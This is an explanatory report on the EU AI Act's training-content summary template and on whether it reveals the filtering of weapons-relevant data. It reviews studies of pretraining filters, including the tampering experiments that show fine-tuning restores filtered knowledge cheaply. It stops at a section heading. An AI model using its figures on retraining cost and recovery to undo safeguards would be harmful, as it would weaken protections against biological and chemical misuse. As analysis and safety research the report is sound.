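# The EU public summary of AI training content and what it reveals about the filtering of hazardous data

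## What is the public summary of training content, and who must publish one?

The public summary of training content is a general description, written by the developer of a large AI model, of the data used to train it. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires developers to publish this summary for the general-purpose AI models they place on the EU market. They must use the template that the European Commission issued on 24 July 2025. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2025.

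Some developers also state that they remove hazardous material from their data before training, such as text that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The public summary is the only account of training data that the AI Act makes all of these companies publish, so it is an obvious place to look for a description of that filtering. But the drafters of the requirement had other readers in mind, especially copyright holders, and this shaped the document.

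### Which models, and which companies

The AI Act distinguishes between a model (the trained component) and a system (the product built around it, such as a chatbot or coding assistant). The duty to publish a summary applies only to general-purpose models. Article 3(63), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

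"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the Commission published guidelines with a cruder test. Under these guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs), according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a copy of the Commission's announcement.

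The provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish the summary. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definition in force: a provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. Article 2 covers providers "in a third country" on the same terms as European ones, so an American or Chinese laboratory that offers its model to European customers owes the same summary as a laboratory in Paris. A model is placed on the market when the provider first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and the duty to publish applies from that moment.

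### What the Act requires

Article 53(1) puts four duties on providers, listed as points (a) to (d) in *Article 53*, the European Commission's online edition of the text. A provider must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their own systems, adopt a copyright policy, and publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The summary is the only one of these that the article itself requires the provider to make public.

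Providers of open-source models must publish the summary too. Article 53(2) exempts them from points (a) and (b), but not (c) or (d), if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and usage information. The European Commission repeats this in a footnote to its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which explains how to comply in 34 numbered paragraphs and an attached form.

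Recital 107 of the Act explains what "sufficiently detailed" means. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act that guide its interpretation but create no duties of their own. This one says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". It could, for example, list the main data collections that went into training, such as large databases and archives, and describe the other sources in a narrative explanation. The recital adds that the summary should take due account of trade secrets and confidential business information.

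The two halves of that phrase are in tension, and the Commission applied them to different things. The summary must be comprehensive in range, covering every stage of training, from pre-training (the first and largest stage, in which the model learns from a mass of text and other material) to post-training (the later stages that shape its behaviour), and every type of source, whether or not copyright protects it. The limit on technical detail applies to depth, so providers need not identify the individual works they used or the exact mix of sources. The Commission also writes, in paragraph 18 of the notice, that it has preserved the confidentiality of "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". Filtering is a form of curation, so the summary may reveal little about how a filter works.

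### Whom the summary is meant to serve

Paragraphs 6 to 12 of the notice set out the aims. Recital 107 refers to "parties with legitimate interests", which the European Commission interprets as several groups, each with a right or interest under EU law.

Rightsholders, such as authors and newspapers, cannot enforce copyright against a developer without some idea of what the developer used. EU copyright law permits text and data mining (the automated analysis of large bodies of material) under certain conditions, one of which is that rightsholders can opt out by reserving their rights. The European Commission explains on its question-and-answer page about the template that the summary should help rightsholders judge how far developers have respected those conditions.

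The summary is also meant for data subjects, the people whose personal data may be in the training material. It describes in one place what the provider scraped from the internet and what it collected from its own users, but it does not replace the privacy information that data protection law requires. The Commission mentions consumers in the same paragraph. Downstream developers, who build products on someone else's model, can use the summary to see how diverse the data are and to correct for gaps that might lead to discrimination or to poor service in smaller languages. The Commission includes researchers under the freedom of science. The last aim concerns competition, because the summary shows whether a provider trained its model on the outputs of another model, a technique called distillation, or on data from users of its own services.

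Of these groups, the Commission's wording is strongest for rightsholders. It says transparency "should help" them, while for every other group it says transparency "may" facilitate, assist or contribute. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, similarly describe the stated goal as transparency about training data and the exercise of rights, "especially regarding IP, copyright, and data protection". The early dispute over the template had a similar focus. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training content*, reported that some providers were worried about their trade secrets and that many rightsholders complained the form would not help them enforce their rights.

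The listed aims do not include preventing mass harm, and no paragraph in the list mentions weapons, biosecurity, cyberattack or any authority responsible for them. Paragraph 11, on researchers, comes closest. It states that greater transparency can allow academic institutions and other organisations to evaluate a model's limitations and "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used". A biosecurity researcher who wants to know whether a developer kept weapons-relevant biology out of its training data can fairly claim to fit that description.

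On balance, paragraph 11 gives researchers a good reason to read the summaries but a weak basis for demanding more from them. In paragraph 18, the Commission explains that it requires more specific details only where people need them to exercise rights under EU law in a meaningful way. For example, a novelist has a copyright to enforce, and someone whose medical history was collected in a web scrape has data protection rights. A biosecurity researcher can cite the freedom of science, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects, but that freedom has not usually included a right to see a company's internal records. The Commission also says only that the summaries "may" benefit research.

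The Act addresses large-scale danger through duties separate from the public summary. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists additional duties for providers of the most advanced models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk. These providers must notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, and report incidents.

### Publication, updates and modified models

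A provider must publish the summary no later than the day it places the model on the EU market. The European Commission expects the provider to post the summary in a clearly visible place on its official website and state clearly which models it covers. The summary should also accompany the model wherever the provider distributes it to the public, such as on a download platform.

A provider must update the summary only if it trains a released model on additional data that make the summary out of date. It must then revise the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data require a "materially significant" change. Each version carries its date and links to any earlier versions.

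The Commission allows one summary to cover several models if its content would be identical for all of them and it names each one. When a base model is already on the EU market and its variants received different additional training, each variant's summary need only describe the data specific to that variant and link to the base model's summary.

A similar rule applies when one company modifies another's model, for example by fine-tuning an open model (training it further) on its own data. If the modification passes a threshold set in the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose AI model and must publish a summary. That summary covers only the data used for the modification and names the original model. This is reasonable, since the company may know little about the original training data, but it means that a single summary can describe a small fraction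 of the data a model learned from. Readers who want the rest have to look for the original model's summary, and an older model may not have one yet.

### Dates and penalties

The reason is a long transition for older models. Three dates matter:

- From 2 August 2025, a provider that places a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a summary with it.
- From 2 August 2026, the Commission can enforce the duty.
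- By 2 August 2027, providers must have published summaries for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025.

For its first year, then, the duty applied to providers, but the Commission had no power to punish a breach. If a model reached Europe in, say, the spring of 2024, the lack of a summary is no sign of a breach until August 2027. Providers of these older models may also leave out information they cannot supply despite their best efforts, because it no longer exists or because retrieving it would impose a disproportionate burden, but they must state and justify the gap in the summary.

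The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, enforces the summary requirement. It may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and may request corrections, but it will not check the training data work by work. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore EUR 15 million for any provider with a turnover of up to EUR 500 million, including a start-up with almost no revenue, and 3% of turnover for larger providers. A company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million.

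These amounts are maximums. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must hear the provider first, weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and keep the fine proportionate. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The AI Office plans to start with technical dialogue rather than fines. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls such dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers, which include requests for information, for cases where dialogue is not enough.

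### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. Much of the commentary on it concerned delay, which applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers or police forces use for certain purposes. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's list of the main changes, gives the new dates for those systems as December 2027 and August 2028 and does not mention training summaries.

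The legal texts support this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrites only one paragraph in the chapter on general-purpose AI models, Article 56(6), which covers how the Commission assesses codes of practice. Those codes are voluntary, and providers cannot use them in place of the template. In the Commission's edition of the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, Article 53(1)(d) has its original wording and Article 101 has the same maximum fine. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendments, also reports that the duties on general-purpose models continue to apply.

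The template is easier to change than the Act. In the last paragraph of the notice, the European Commission commits to monitoring how the template works in practice and reviewing it where necessary. The Commission could probably add a field for providers to describe how they filter hazardous material without new legislation, as long as the result was still a summary of training content under Article 53(1)(d).

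## What is hazardous-data filtering, and what must be known to judge it?

Hazardous-data filtering means removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model does not learn it. A new field in the template would help only if it covered the right facts, which depend on how filtering works and how it fails.

Developers can also act after training, by teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests or by trying to make it forget hazardous knowledge. But anyone who has downloaded a model can train it further, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of such training, or fewer, consistently undo these safeguards. (A step is one small adjustment to the model, based on a batch of text.) Developers who filter training data hope that knowledge a model never learned will be harder to add than suppressed knowledge is to restore.

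### How a filter works

O'Brien and his co-authors, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, published their filter's design and code, so the filter is a good worked example.

The team first defined what counted as hazardous. They started from WMDP, a public benchmark that tests knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction but fairly harmless in itself. Its makers had collected 24,453 scientific papers on the biological part of the subject, and the team used these as examples of what to remove. They call this material "biothreat proxy knowledge" because it stands in for truly dangerous text, which they did not want to work with.

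The main training set held about 410 million documents, too many for a large model to read closely, so the team next ran a simple text search as a first pass. The search used a blocklist of 6,178 words and phrases, which the team built by having a language model extract telltale scientific terms from the papers. It flagged documents containing two or more listed terms. The rest, about 92%, went into training with no further check.

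A blocklist cannot distinguish a paper on weapons-relevant virology from a news story about a vaccine, so a classifier scores the flagged documents in a second stage. The classifier is a small language model trained on labelled examples (about 198,000 in this case) to estimate how likely a document is to be hazardous. The developer sets a threshold, and the filter removes every document that scores above it.

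A developer can replace the documents that filtering removes. In one version, O'Brien and his co-authors substituted documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the training data still contained about as much science as before. Even the most thorough filtering with both the blocklist and the classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

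### Recall, false positives and the threshold

A filter can miss hazardous documents or remove harmless ones, and each kind of error has its own measure:

- Recall = hazardous documents removed ÷ all hazardous documents
- False positive rate = harmless documents removed ÷ all harmless documents

In a hypothetical collection of one million documents, 1,000 are hazardous. A filter with a low threshold might have a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 5%, so it would remove 980 hazardous documents and 49,950 harmless ones. With a higher threshold, recall might fall to 80% and the false positive rate to 0.5%. The filter would then remove only 4,995 harmless documents, but it would leave 200 hazardous ones in the training data instead of 20. For a given classifier, the developer can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

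O'Brien and his co-authors chose to remove more documents than necessary. They set their classifier's threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the filter kept only documents that looked almost certainly harmless. At that setting, it removed about 5% of the documents in the last phase of training. In another version, they set the threshold at 0.5, and the filter removed about 2%.

Error rates also depend heavily on the test documents. On the team's broader test set, the blocklist alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, so fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites that precision as evidence that developers struggle to get good labels at scale. The recall, the precision and the size of the test set together imply a false positive rate of about 69%, but the test set was full of ordinary biology papers, the hardest harmless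 documents to tell apart from hazardous ones. Across the real training data, the blocklist flagged only 8.42% of documents, so its false positive rate there cannot have been much above 8%.

### Two experiments from August 2025

To find out how their filter affected a model, O'Brien and his co-authors trained several language models from scratch, identical except for their data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion tokens came from general web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a final "annealing" phase, came from better material with more science in it.

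One model was trained on the unfiltered data. For another, a strong filter removed every document that the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in annealing. A third model used the same strong filter in the main phase but a weaker one in annealing, where the classifier rechecked flagged documents and the filter removed 4.96% of the annealing documents.

The team then tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43%, the strongly filtered model 35% and the weakly filtered one 34%. Guessing would score 25%. In a harder format, in which the model never sees the options side by side, the strong filter lowered the score from 36% to 24%,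 no better than guessing. The average score on four tests of general ability hardly changed, at 56.1% without a filter, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one. Filtering isn't expected to improve general knowledge, so differences of this size are probably chance variation between training runs.

The most cited result comes from a tampering test in which O'Brien and his co-authors trained the finished models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. The researchers caution that an attacker who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect finding good text to train on to be harder, since WMDP's makers reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and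 tests.

Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous text supplied in their prompts. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. This matters because many AI products can search the web. The team replies in a footnote that a person with such a search tool could look up the same material without the model. That is a fair answer if the attacker only needs to find a fact, but a weaker one if he needs help understanding a paper he has already found.

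In the second experiment, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of detecting this information, from matching a list of names to using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, to check each document against written rules. Running the large model over a whole training set was too expensive, so the researchers used a much smaller one trained on labelled examples. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents.

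Chen and colleagues report that filtering cut performance on weapons-related questions by 33%, measured as the share of the model's lead over guessing (25%) that was lost. The score itself fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Scores for general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose showed no significant drop. By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 42% of the lead on multiple-choice questions, although the comparison is rough because the two tests differ.

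The headline figure makes this evidence look stronger than it is. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so it had little weapons-related knowledge to lose, and the experiment is weak evidence about models that have a great deal. Chen and colleagues also left it to future work to test whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

### What the 2026 experiments added

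Later work supports the claim that filtering removes knowledge selectively. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tested two methods, removing whole documents and hiding only the medical tokens. An unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model on medical text with about one thirtieth of the training computation under document filtering, and about one seven-thousandth under token filtering. The gap in computation grew with model size.

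*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in a different kind of model. Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them to predict, for instance, what a mutation will do. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, with a greater effect in larger models, but left their performance on other tasks about the same.

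Both groups worked with models far smaller than leading commercial ones, so the trend may not continue in larger models. Rathi and Radford themselves warn that a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

The 2026 results on durability are less encouraging. Maiwald and his co-authors trained their filtered protein models on the sequences they had held back, and almost all the lost performance returned. For the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on a single high-end chip and cost less than $80. They also estimated that one attack to undo the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, and certainly less than $100, if the attacker already had suitable text. The 10,000 steps are therefore impressive compared with other safeguards, but cheap in absolute terms. The remaining protection comes from the difficulty of collecting the data, which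 is slight for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are public.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports an even faster recovery. A model of about one billion parameters, filtered for medicine, matched its unfiltered counterpart on medical text after only 100,000 tokens of further training, roughly the length of a novel, compared with 305 million tokens in the earlier attack. Much of the difference probably comes from what the two teams measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicts medical prose, which may improve as the model picks up vocabulary and style, while WMDP's questions require knowing particular facts.

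They propose using the removed documents instead of discarding them. At regular intervals during pre-training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting those documents. An attacker then needed about 20 times as much medical text to catch up. This result, though from small models, shows that filtering alone leaves a good deal of room for improvement.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes a similar middle position. It says filtering is effective against some unwanted capabilities, and more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It lists cost, filtering errors and damage to data quality as limits.

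### Does useful science go too?

A fair objection to such filters is that they remove lawful and valuable science. Much of the information that could help an attacker also helps people who develop vaccines or track outbreaks. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", and by design it flags many harmless papers.

The measured losses from filtering are small and occur mainly in subjects close to the one removed. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mostly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, but they saw no significant drop there at their chosen threshold. Rathi and Radford found a slight loss in biology when they filtered medical content token by token, and none in other subjects. The clearest results are from Glarou and Jaggi, who scored models by how badly they predicted the right answers to exam questions.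 In their largest model, filtering raised this error by 1.27 for medicine, 0.44 for biology (about a third as much) and 0.03 for general subjects. However, they removed a fifth of the training text, far more than O'Brien and his co-authors did.

These tests also don't measure the effect on the people who have most to lose from filtering. To check that the model had kept its knowledge of harmless biology, O'Brien and his co-authors used high-school and college questions, and left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the hazardous material. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means a working virologist can learn very little from the reassuring scores about whether a filtered model would still be useful to her.

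Developers may do better to keep the hazardous knowledge and control who can use it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could let trusted users connect a filtered model to a database of the sensitive material. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, instead store each sensitive subject in a separate part of the model, which the developer can switch on or off. One such model approximates five separate models that each had different data removed. Anthropic, which took part in the work, says that training many filtered versions of a leading model would cost too much. It also says that the results are preliminary and that none of its production models use the method. Neither approach helps with models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot tell whether a user is a virologist or an attacker.

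### Seven facts needed to judge a filter

O'Brien and his co-authors complained in 2025 that developers who mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had filtered, how, how much, or how they had evaluated the result. One of them, Stella Biderman, told Fortune (2025) that companies withhold such details for competitive reasons and because of concerns about copyright. The experiments above suggest that readers also need to know which stages of training the filtering covered, its error rates, and how removed material can come back. A reader who lacks any one of these seven details can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

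1. What counted as hazardous. Maiwald and his co-authors compared a filter for all viral proteins and their close relatives with one for viruses that infect humans. The broad filter removed 42 times as many entries and had about 1.6 times the effect in a mid-sized model. Narrow filters mostly affected the virus families they removed. "We removed dangerous viruses" could describe either, and a reader might wrongly assume that the model is also weak on the families left in.

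2. The method. Rathi and Radford's two filters had the same target, medical content, and both used a trained classifier. Yet in their largest models token filtering set the model back more than 200 times as far as document filtering, measured in computation. A developer that says only that it used "a classifier" leaves out the detail that made the difference.

3. The training stages covered. In *Deep Ignorance*, scientific papers made up nearly a quarter of the text in the annealing phase. A developer could filter its web pages, say so truthfully, and then give the model unfiltered virology papers in the last weeks of training.

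4. The amount removed. O'Brien and his co-authors trained versions of their model with filters that took out anywhere from 0.94% to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase, and "filtered for biothreat knowledge" would be true of them all. A large figure proves little by itself, however. In annealing, the strong filter removed nearly twice as much as the weaker one, and the resulting model did no worse on the general tests by more than a few points and no better at forgetting on the multiple-choice questions.

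5. The error rates, and the documents used to measure them. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on artificial documents written by a language model. The one based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, with a score of 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines recall and precision. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than one with no filter at all. The authors suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. Anyone who had seen only the 0.96 would have picked the wrong filter.

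6. The routes by which removed material could return. Web search and deliberate retraining are the obvious ones, but innocent training can also restore an ability. When Maiwald and his co-authors trained a filtered model further on laboratory data about non-viral proteins only, it made up 63% of its original shortfall in predicting the effects of viral mutations. A model can also combine harmless parts. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, removed every picture that an automated checker had flagged from a set of 1.5 million web images, and the resulting model still had an unsafe output rate of 23.1%. Images are a long way from weapons knowledge, but "the data contained none" clearly does not guarantee "the model cannot do it".

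7. The effect on the trained model, compared with an unfiltered twin. Rathi and Radford found that even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text, with no filter at all, and they had to switch to more educational text before they could measure anything. A low score on a weapons test may therefore mean only that the model is small or weak. The twin settles the matter, but it requires a second training run, which for a leading commercial model would be very expensive.

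## What does the template ask, and must a provider disclose hazardous-data filtering in it?

Providers do not have to disclose hazardous-data filtering as such. The template has no field for it. The only field about removing dangerous or unlawful material, section 3.2, covers content that is illegal under EU law, and most hazardous data is not illegal. A provider may still have to describe part of a filter when answering another question, and some fields could indirectly show that a filter was used.

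Blankvoort and colleagues describe the template as a six-page Word document with sections on general information, data sources and data processing. They turned it into 242 checks for judging a finished summary, only 17 of which concern data processing, the section where filtering would naturally belong. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template is the "sole guidance" for these summaries, so a provider need not answer questions from other sources.

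### Section 1: general information

Sections 1.1 and 1.2 identify the provider, the model versions and any earlier model that the provider modified. Section 1.2 should also link to any other public documentation, such as the model card. A provider that describes its filters in that documentation may therefore direct readers to the description without mentioning filtering in the summary itself.

In Section 1.3, the provider reports the amount of training data by ticking one of three size bands for each modality (a kind of data, such as text or images). For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The European Commission wants the size after pre-processing, so the figure excludes data that a filter has already removed.

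To calculate how much a filter removed, a reader would need the size of the data before filtering, but providers report only the size of what remains. The size bands are also far too wide for this calculation. A set of 550 billion tokens, as large as the one O'Brien et al. used, falls in the middle band and would still fall there if a filter had removed 99% of it. Providers may instead state an approximate size in another unit, but again only for the data that remains.

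The rest of section 1.3 covers the types of content included, the languages, the date of the latest data and, if the provider has the information readily available, other characteristics such as regional ones. The Commission's examples of content types include scientific text and source code. A provider could truthfully write "scientific text" whether it removed every paper on dangerous viruses or kept them all.

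### Section 2: data sources

A rule at the top of section 2 keeps most filtering out of the list of datasets. The European Commission defines a dataset as "a single, pre-packaged collection of data", and a provider that filters such a collection should not report the result as a new dataset. If two companies download the same public web archive and one removes everything on weapons-relevant biology, both list the archive under its ordinary name. The rule probably exists to keep the list readable, since every developer cleans its data in some way.

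Section 2.1 covers datasets compiled by third parties that anyone can download for free, such as snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The provider must name and link to the "large" ones. A dataset is large if, in any modality, it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets the provider used in that modality. The provider need only describe the smaller ones in general terms.

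Size again means size after filtering, so heavy filtering of a specialised collection can mean that the provider no longer has to name it. For example, a provider might use 1,000 billion tokens of public text, including 35 billion from a collection of biology papers. Without filtering, the collection makes up 3.5% of the total, so the provider must name it. If a filter removes 6 billion tokens of hazardous papers from the collection, 29 billion remain out of 994 billion, or 2.9%, and the provider can leave the collection off the list.

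Section 2.1 also contains the question on the form most likely to lead a provider to disclose hazardous-data filtering. A provider that used only part of a large dataset must "indicate the general approach to selecting those parts". It is arguable whether filtering out hazardous data counts as selecting parts.

Section 2.2 covers private data. For datasets under a commercial licence from rightsholders, the provider only ticks "yes" and marks the modality. The provider names other private datasets if they are publicly known and describes the rest in general terms. A scientific publisher's licensed archive could easily hold some of the most detailed biology in the training data, but the summary would show only the "yes" and the modality.

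Section 2.3 requires more detail about web pages that the provider scraped or had someone scrape on its behalf. The provider names its crawlers (the programs that collect the pages), states their purpose and the period of collection, explains how they handle paywalls and opt-outs, and describes the types of website they visited. It must also list the top 10% of domains, ranked by the amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. For two million domains, a large company would list 200,000 and a small one 1,000.

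The list covers only domains whose content the provider used for training, so a site that a filter blocked entirely won't appear. But a site may also be missing because the crawler never visited it, its owner opted out, or it was too small to make the list. A filter may also have removed any number of pages from a listed site. Entries take the form "example.com", so a virology journal and a cookery magazine on the same publisher's domain share one entry. The European Commission recommends that providers tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped a site that isn't listed. This is voluntary, and the answer would cover whether the provider scraped the site, not what a filter removed from it.

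In Section 2.4, the provider states whether it trained on users' conversations with its models or on data from its other services. Section 2.6 covers any other data, such as books the provider digitised itself and examples written by paid annotators. Neither section includes a question about removing data.

Section 2.5 covers synthetic data, which AI models generate for use in training. It excludes "the use of AI models to clean or enrich data", so the provider need not mention a typical filter's AI classifier here. The section is more useful for tracing how removed knowledge might return, since text from a model trained on unfiltered data could reintroduce what the filter took out. The provider must name any model on the market that it used to generate training data, and must give some information about unreleased ones.

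### Section 3.1: copyright opt-outs

In Section 3.1, providers state whether they have signed the code of practice, which includes commitments on copyright, and describe the measures they take before and during data collection to respect opt-outs. The Commission did more for rightsholders than for any other readers, yet even they learn little about filters. *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* (Scannell, Moore and Keaveny, 2025), by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, points out that the template does not compel developers to disclose how they filtered out the works of people who had opted out. The template also gives no one a way to check independently that developers did so. Biosecurity researchers have a weaker claim under the notice than rightsholders such as novelists, so they can hardly expect to learn more about filtering.

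### Section 3.2: removal of illegal content

Section 3.2 has a single box, where the provider gives a "general description of measures taken" to "avoid or remove illegal content under Union law". The European Commission lists blacklists, keywords and model-based classifiers as examples. Providers need not reveal specific details of their internal business practices or trade secrets.

The examples closely fit a hazardous-data filter. *Deep Ignorance*, for instance, used a keyword blocklist followed by a model-based classifier. So if a provider can leave such a filter out of section 3.2, it must be because of what the filter removes, not how it works.

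The instructions call these measures "advisable" where the data are likely to include illegal or unlawful content. They mention child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of works protected by intellectual property rights. But the template itself does not require a provider to remove anything, and a provider that had taken no measures could presumably complete the field by saying so.

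The last sentence of the instructions excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". This appears to exempt providers from describing how they choose good text over bad, which is commercially valuable information. Hazardous-data filtering is meant to reduce a capability, so arguably the exclusion doesn't cover it, but "for example" means that the exclusion could also cover selection with other aims. The distinction makes little practical difference, because even if the exclusion doesn't cover a filter, section 3.2 applies only if the filter is aimed at illegal content.

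The Commission's reason for including the section also suggests that it isn't aimed at hazardous data. In paragraph 15 of the notice, the Commission refers to the risk that a model might reproduce illegal content and spread it at scale. Developers filter hazardous data because of a different risk, that a model will learn from lawful text and then help someone do harm without reproducing that text.

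### Does hazardous data count as terrorist content?

Terrorist content is the example in section 3.2 that comes closest to hazardous data. The template does not define "terrorist content", but *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) does, and it requires websites and other services that host users' material to remove such content within one hour of an official order. The regulation does not govern training data, but the Commission presumably meant the term in the same sense.

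Article 2(7) of the regulation lists five kinds of material. Four are incitement to terrorist offences, requests to commit or contribute to them, requests to take part in a terrorist group's activities, and threats. The other is instruction on making or using explosives, firearms, other weapons or "noxious or hazardous substances", or on other specific methods, for the purpose of a terrorist offence. Recital 11 explicitly mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear substances. Section 3.2 therefore appears to cover much of what a hazardous-data filter would remove.

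The words about purpose narrow the definition considerably. In recital 11 they follow a comma at the end of the list, which suggests that they apply to all of it. A reader could instead take them to qualify only the "other specific methods", which would make any instruction on hazardous substances terrorist content. Article 1(3) supports applying them to the whole list, because it excludes material that people disseminate for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to prevent or counter terrorism, and makes the "true purpose" of the dissemination decisive.

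Virologists might publish a journal article for other virologists about what makes a certain virus spread more easily between mammals, and public health agencies may use it to watch for dangerous strains. Under Article 1(3) the article is not terrorist content, so section 3.2 does not apply to it. But a developer worried about biological weapons might remove it before almost anything else.

If a terrorist group copied passages from the article into a manual for its followers, the manual would be terrorist content. A language model could learn the same biology from either document.

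The law considers purpose and context because it also has to protect free speech. FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, stresses that measures against terrorist content must not reach legitimate material. A developer, however, fears harm from the information itself, regardless of who published it or why. O'Brien and his co-authors used scientific papers as their examples of what to remove, and the research exception would ordinarily cover those. A filter trained on such examples could work perfectly and still remove hardly any terrorist content.

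The rest of section 3.2 adds little. Its list of examples begins with "in particular", so a text that is unlawful under another EU rule would also count. A virology paper from a pirate library would count, but because it was pirated. A provider that avoided pirate libraries would unintentionally exclude some hazardous science and could report the measure without mentioning biology.

### The case for a broader duty

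One could still argue that a provider must disclose a hazardous-data filter. A filter aimed at chemical and biological weapons will catch attack manuals as well as journal articles, and the manuals are terrorist content, so the filter is a measure under section 3.2. The European Commission also expects providers to report in good faith and in "an accurate and comprehensive manner" (paragraph 25 of the notice).

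This argument seems right, but it produces almost no information. The provider could truthfully write that it uses keyword lists and classifiers to remove terrorist content, which is all that a request for a general description clearly demands. Readers could not tell from that statement whether the same classifier had also removed lawful virology.

The question in section 2.1 is a better argument for disclosure, because it doesn't depend on anything being illegal. A provider that filters documents out of a large public dataset trains on only part of it, so on a literal reading of the question, the provider must indicate its general approach to selecting that part.

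But the Commission uses the word "filtering" elsewhere in section 2 when it means filtering. "Selecting those parts" could mean taking the French pages of a web archive, or the snapshots from certain years. The literal reading would also cover practically every large dataset, since developers routinely remove duplicates and junk. Even if that reading is correct, a provider might satisfy the question with a sentence about filtering "for quality and safety", and the question doesn't extend to scraped or licensed material.

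The narrow reading is therefore more convincing. It fits the wording of section 3.2, the reason given in paragraph 15, and the confidentiality the Commission granted to data curation in paragraph 18. Mondaq's legal briefing *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* takes the same view and describes the field as a narrative account of measures to detect and remove illegal content.

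A provider probably breaks no rule by leaving its hazardous-data filter out of the summary, though some developers volunteer this information. Readers can't tell from the omission whether a provider filters hazardous data, because a company with a thorough filter and one with none could submit the same answers.

### Section 3.3: optional information

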